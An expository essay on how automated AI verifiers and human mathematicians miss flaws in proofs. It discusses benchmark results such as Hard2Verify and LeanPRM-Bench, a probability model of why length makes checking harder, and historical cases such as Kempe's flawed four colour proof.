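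*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an omission that the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted and human graders rejected. The problem asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote α as an integer m plus a fractional part β and argued by cases, but left out the case where m is even and β is between 0 and 1/3.

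The missing case is easy to prove. Let k be the smallest whole number with kβ ≥ 1. For n = k, the sum is mk(k + 1)/2 + 1. Since m is even, this is one more than a multiple of k, so α fails. A verifier that checks the missing case finds that the claim holds there too, and may then accept the proof despite the omission.

A true conclusion also makes people less critical of an argument. Evans, Barston and Pollard tested this in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983) by giving people short arguments, varying separately whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with a believable conclusion but 10% of those with an unbelievable one. A similar experiment on verifiers would pair flawed proofs of true statements with equally flawed proofs of false ones.

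### Polished frameworks and strong authors

Ma and colleagues examined the errors of ProofGrader, their automatic grader, which runs o3 five times with a reference proof and a marking scheme and takes the median score. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. The researchers then read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more.

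In the overrated proofs, ProofGrader often treated fatal gaps as minor omissions. It also rewarded polished frameworks without checking that they applied. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof for a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad builds an elaborate argument from a height function. The argument works only if certain paths don't cross and the resulting order is consistent, and the proof checks neither. In other cases, the proof had every part listed in the marking scheme, but its central claim was false.

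A grader is more likely to overrate a flawed proof when it has no reference proof to compare it with. Without the reference proof and marking scheme, o3 gave one proof for a Putnam problem 7 points. With them, it gave the same proof 1 point, because an inequality in the proof fails when some of the numbers involved are larger than 1 in absolute value. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two kinds of grading differed most and found that 80% were sophisticated in presentation but had basic logical errors. They don't report how many of the other proofs were equally sophisticated in presentation, so this figure alone doesn't show that presentation misled the grader.

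Technical vocabulary can hide a gap because the reader needs specialist knowledge to notice it. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from First Proof, the test based on mathematicians' current research. An AI-written proof about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, has to show that an operation reverses a relation. It states that the operation carries the relation to its reverse, "which is precisely the asserted reversal". The referees objected that the proof gives no calculation or argument for this.

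Style itself affects how accurately a verifier judges proofs, since ProofRM's accuracy changed when Yang and colleagues restyled its test proofs. But their forum-style versions were terser as well as less formal, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of polish.

There is better evidence that errors are harder to detect in proofs by stronger models. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve problems, then used all three as verifiers. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for every verifier to catch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest overall. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest solver, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. The problems came from the same pool, so differences between them can't explain much of these results. The trained o4-mini described earlier also graded stronger models' proofs less accurately.

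Part of the effect comes from how many proofs deserve a zero, rather than from how well their flaws are hidden. ProofGrader's average error was only 0.43 points on proofs by two small models, compared with 0.93 on its main test set. Ma and colleagues explain that about 70% of the small models' proofs deserved zero, which makes them easy to grade.

People also respond to the author's name. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos found that students and research mathematicians sometimes rated an argument as more persuasive when they knew an expert had written it. They concluded that the name matters only when the reader is uncertain about the argument. A gap in a proof creates that uncertainty, because the reader has to guess whether the author could fill it.

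### Sound steps in a broken plan

A reader who checks one step at a time will miss some flaws. In the olympiad solution about the set S, discussed earlier, a lemma uses a proposition as if it were stronger than it is. The proposition is correct, and the lemma's reasoning would be sound if the stronger version were true, so the error can be found only by comparing the proposition with the lemma's use of it.

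Kong and colleagues suspect that this is a general weakness. They conclude that verifiers struggle to examine an argument as a whole, because nearly 90% of the flaws that both of their models missed were reasoning or structural errors. That is plausible for structural errors, but a reasoning error such as an unjustified leap or a false claim can be confined to one line, so the share of errors in these two categories doesn't establish their conclusion.

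A model may also miss errors that it rarely makes. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs had structural errors, yet it overlooked 25 such errors in other proofs. However, across 11 models, those that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more of the flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78 on 31 doctoral-level problems). They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (a correlation of −0.49). GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance about a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation.

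The block-by-block method of Barkallah and colleagues addresses the problem by writing out each claim's premises next to its proof. In their experiments on competition proofs, checking each step with either no context or the whole solution as context gave worse results than their method, which suggests that the choice of context matters. A verifier needs the results that a step relies on, in the form the proof established.

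### Why length makes checking harder

A longer proof gives the reader more opportunities to object to a sound step. Suppose that a reader wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, independently of the others, and rejects a proof if any step is flagged. The probability of rejecting a correct proof with n steps is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1%, the reader rejects about 10% of correct 10-step proofs and 33% of correct 40-step proofs.

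To reject only 10% of correct 40-step proofs, the reader has to reduce f, the chance of flagging a sound step, to about 0.26%. The reader then also misses more flaws. How many more depends on how well the reader can tell sound steps from flawed ones. Suppose the reader's doubt about a step follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both kinds of step but a higher average for flawed ones, and the reader flags every step whose doubt is above some threshold. If the reader catches 70% of flawed steps at the threshold for f = 1%, they catch only 52% at the threshold for f = 0.26%. A proof with one flawed step then passes 27% of the time if it has 10 steps and f = 1%, and 43% of the time if it has 40 steps and f = 0.26%. These figures allow for flawed proofs that are rejected only because the reader flags a sound step.

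The assumption of independence is unrealistic. A reader who misunderstands a definition may object to every step that uses it, so false alarms cluster in a few proofs. The chance of rejecting a correct proof therefore grows more slowly with length than the formula predicts. A flaw can also have strange consequences later in the proof, giving the reader more chances to notice it.

Kong and colleagues give an example of dependence between repeated readings of a proof, rather than between steps. On 94 held-out proofs, their trained verifier accepted 81.4% of the valid ones. They then had it read each proof eight times and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight readings. If the readings had been independent, only 0.814^8, or 19%, of the valid proofs would have passed, but 79.4% did. The share of flawed proofs rejected rose from 77% to 85%, so most of the flawed proofs that passed one reading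 also passed the other seven.

Reading a proof more thoroughly may help a verifier more than reading it repeatedly. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick readings by the small model GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy barely changed. Letting it reason for longer in a single reading raised its score for labelling steps from 60 to 71.

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of length directly, using artificial logic problems that take one to five deductions, the longest with up to 13 written steps. The researchers reversed half of the statements in each solution and had models with 3 to 8 billion parameters label every statement true or false. As the solutions got longer, the share of correct labels stayed nearly constant, but the share of solutions with every label correct fell. This is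 expected if each label has the same independent chance of being correct. At 95% accuracy per step, all 13 labels would be correct about half the time. Because half the statements in these solutions were wrong, the results may not carry over to long proofs with one hidden flaw.

Surrounding text may also make an error harder to see. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs in simple formal logic. The models often wrote proofs containing steps that they could recognise as invalid when they saw the same inference by itself. This shows that a model can miss an error it is able to recognise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of surrounding text, because it compares writing with checking.

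For natural proofs, the evidence on length is indirect. Barkallah and colleagues found that reading a whole competition proof caught about as many errors as checking it in blocks, around 90% after eight runs. On entire research papers, checking in blocks caught clearly more, but papers are harder as well as longer, so length may not explain the difference. Pandit and colleagues report that models tend to start well and go wrong after a few steps, but not whether verifiers miss errors more often at some positions. To find out, one could insert the same flaw early and late in the same proof, or pad the proof with sound steps.

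### How often current models catch flaws

Hard2Verify is one of the more demanding tests of proof checking because its errors occurred naturally in solutions written by strong models. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions, and kept 200 solutions by the three models mentioned above. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, with several rounds of review. They counted a step as correct only if it was true, sufficiently justified and independent of any earlier mistake, and they found 780 incorrect steps.

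Weak verifiers accept almost every solution on this test, flawed or correct. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that, when it had to name the first error, it found the error in about 1% of flawed solutions and accepted about 98% of correct ones.

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models on IMO-GradingBench (the human-graded olympiad proofs used earlier), Hard2Verify and the 200 proofs of LeanPRM-Bench. IMO-GradingBench has a four-level scale, and they count only the top grade as correct. The first two columns again give the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect proofs. The last column gives the percentage of proofs for which the model's label matches Lean's at every step.

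| Model | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | LeanPRM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 71.7 |

A score of 85 still leaves many flawed proofs among those that a model accepts. If Claude Fable 5.1 is equally accurate on correct and incorrect solutions in IMO-GradingBench, about 28% of the solutions it accepts would fall short of the top grade, since only 30% of all the solutions are correct. Some of these flawed solutions have only small defects.

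The scores also depend on the test setup. In Pandit and colleagues' own 2025 test, GPT-5 scored 89.7 on the same measure of Hard2Verify, higher than any of the newer models in the table. The two teams used different prompts and reasoning limits, which are a more likely explanation for the gap than a decline in ability.

Errors in research mathematics are harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later acknowledged errors, 109 in total. In one paper, the proof of a lemma ignored one of the two equations that define a set. The main result depended on this lemma, and according to the correction, nobody knows whether the result is true. After eight runs with either checking method, the small model GPT-5.4 mini had still missed about 40% of the known errors. In a separate set of 16 First Proof solutions, referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54%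 of them in one reading of the whole proof and 66% when it checked the proof in blocks.

### The 26 proofs that four models mislabelled

The four commercial models, each run once on LeanPRM-Bench, all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If the models erred independently at the rates in the table, the expected number would be less than one. Either the models tend to fail on the same proofs or some of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

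Wrong labels could account for much of the overlap. The audit described earlier found that 43% of the rejected steps in the two largest classes of error were sound. Those classes supply about half of LeanPRM's incorrect proofs. If the same rates apply to the benchmark's 100 incorrect proofs, about 22 of them have a sound step labeled as the first error, and a model that reads those proofs correctly can't match the labels.

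Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues print two of the 26 proofs, and in both, the models' answers and the labels each contain errors. One is the proof about 1,985 numbers described earlier, where Lean rejected step 5 but the visible gap is in step 6. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected to step 6, which seems right. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted every step.

The other proof concerns quadratics f_i(x) = x² + a_i x + b_i for which a_i² − 4b_i has the same value c for every i. The sum of any two of them has two distinct real zeros, and one has to show that the sum of all n does too. The proof derives

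Σa_i² ≤ (a_p + a_q)Σa_i − n·a_p·a_q,

where a_p and a_q are presumably the largest and smallest of the a_i. In step 19 it introduces the letter S for Σa_i, and there it ends. All four models accepted all 19 steps.

The rest of the proof is short. Completing the square in the inequality gives

nΣa_i² − S² ≤ n²(a_p − a_q)²/4.

The condition on pairs gives (a_p − a_q)² < 4c, so the right-hand side is less than n²c. The discriminant of the full sum, n²c − (nΣa_i² − S²), is therefore positive. But the proof includes none of this, so a verifier should reject it. The models overlooked a missing ending, which is a structural error, but the label marks step 19 as incorrect, and that step only defines a letter. A reader could reasonably call all 19 steps correct and the proof incomplete, but LeanPRM's format doesn't allow this answer.

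A 4-billion-parameter verifier from a longer LeanPRM training run labelled 8 of the 26 proofs exactly as Lean did. Lean accepted two of these 8, so the commercial models probably marked sound steps in them as wrong. Averaged over three runs, the verifier matched Lean's labels on 29.5% of the 26 proofs, up from 7.7% before training. It may have learned to find gaps that the larger models miss, or to follow Lean's conventions. The 8 include both printed proofs, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the other 6 follow such conventions.

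The small verifier also mislabelled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four large commercial models labelled correctly. In one, it accepted a false algebraic identity in the proof of an inequality for positive numbers a, b and c. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, the two sides of the identity are 44 and 74. Like the error in the AM-GM example, this one is repairable, because a similar identity is true and serves the same purpose. A reader can find a false identity like this one with a single substitution, but can't find a missing ending by calculation.

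A mathematician would have to read the 26 proofs to say how many contain a flaw that all four models missed. The number is probably well below 26.

### How people check proofs

Older research on human readers shows similar weaknesses. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Selden and Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four student-written arguments for one theorem, that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. At first the students were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of an interview that made them reconsider each argument, they were right 81% of the time, so they could find many of the flaws when prompted to look again. They had tended to focus on surface features and overlook an argument's structure.

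*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they read proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulas and other surface features. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, presumably to work out why one follows from the other, as a reader must when a proof has a gap. Even so, the mathematicians disagreed about whether some short proofs were valid.

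Whether mathematicians accept a gap in a proof can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Weber observed eight mathematicians judging arguments. When they doubted a step, they sometimes proved it and sometimes only tried examples. How they checked an argument depended partly on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written it.

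*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), by Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that mathematicians disagree over gaps in proofs. They showed 109 research mathematicians an argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The argument starts from the rule for integrating x^k, which works for every k except −1, and lets k approach −1. With a suitable constant, the rule gives (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1), which approaches ln x. But the argument doesn't justify taking the limit inside the integral.

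About 27% of the mathematicians judged the argument valid, and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they hadn't just overlooked the gap. More careful reading can't remove this kind of disagreement. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus had a set of written rules about omissions, which may be why most of their disagreements came from overlooked errors.

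Experts who grade AI-written proofs disagree too. When two of Ma and colleagues' graders scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. For their First Proof benchmark, Barkallah and colleagues began with 39 solutions by four AI systems and dropped one system whose proofs had many errors. They then kept only the 16 solutions that all referees considered essentially flawless or all considered in need of major revision. If each system contributed about ten solutions, this second step removed nearly half of those from the other three systems.

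Expert readers can also miss a flaw for years. In *On the Geographical Problem of the Four Colours* (1879), Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood's *Map-Colour Theorem* (1890) showed the mistake in it.

Kempe's method colours all of a map except one region and then adjusts the colours to free one for that region. In the hardest case, the region has five neighbours that together use all four colours. Kempe tried to free a colour with two exchanges, each of which swaps two colours throughout a connected part of the map. Either exchange works on the original colouring, so a reader who checks them separately finds nothing wrong. But the first exchange can change which regions the second one reaches, so the colour that the proof needs may not become free.

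The four colour theorem is true, though Appel and Haken didn't prove it until 1976, with the help of a computer. Most of Kempe's argument was also sound, and Heawood reused it to prove that five colours are always enough.
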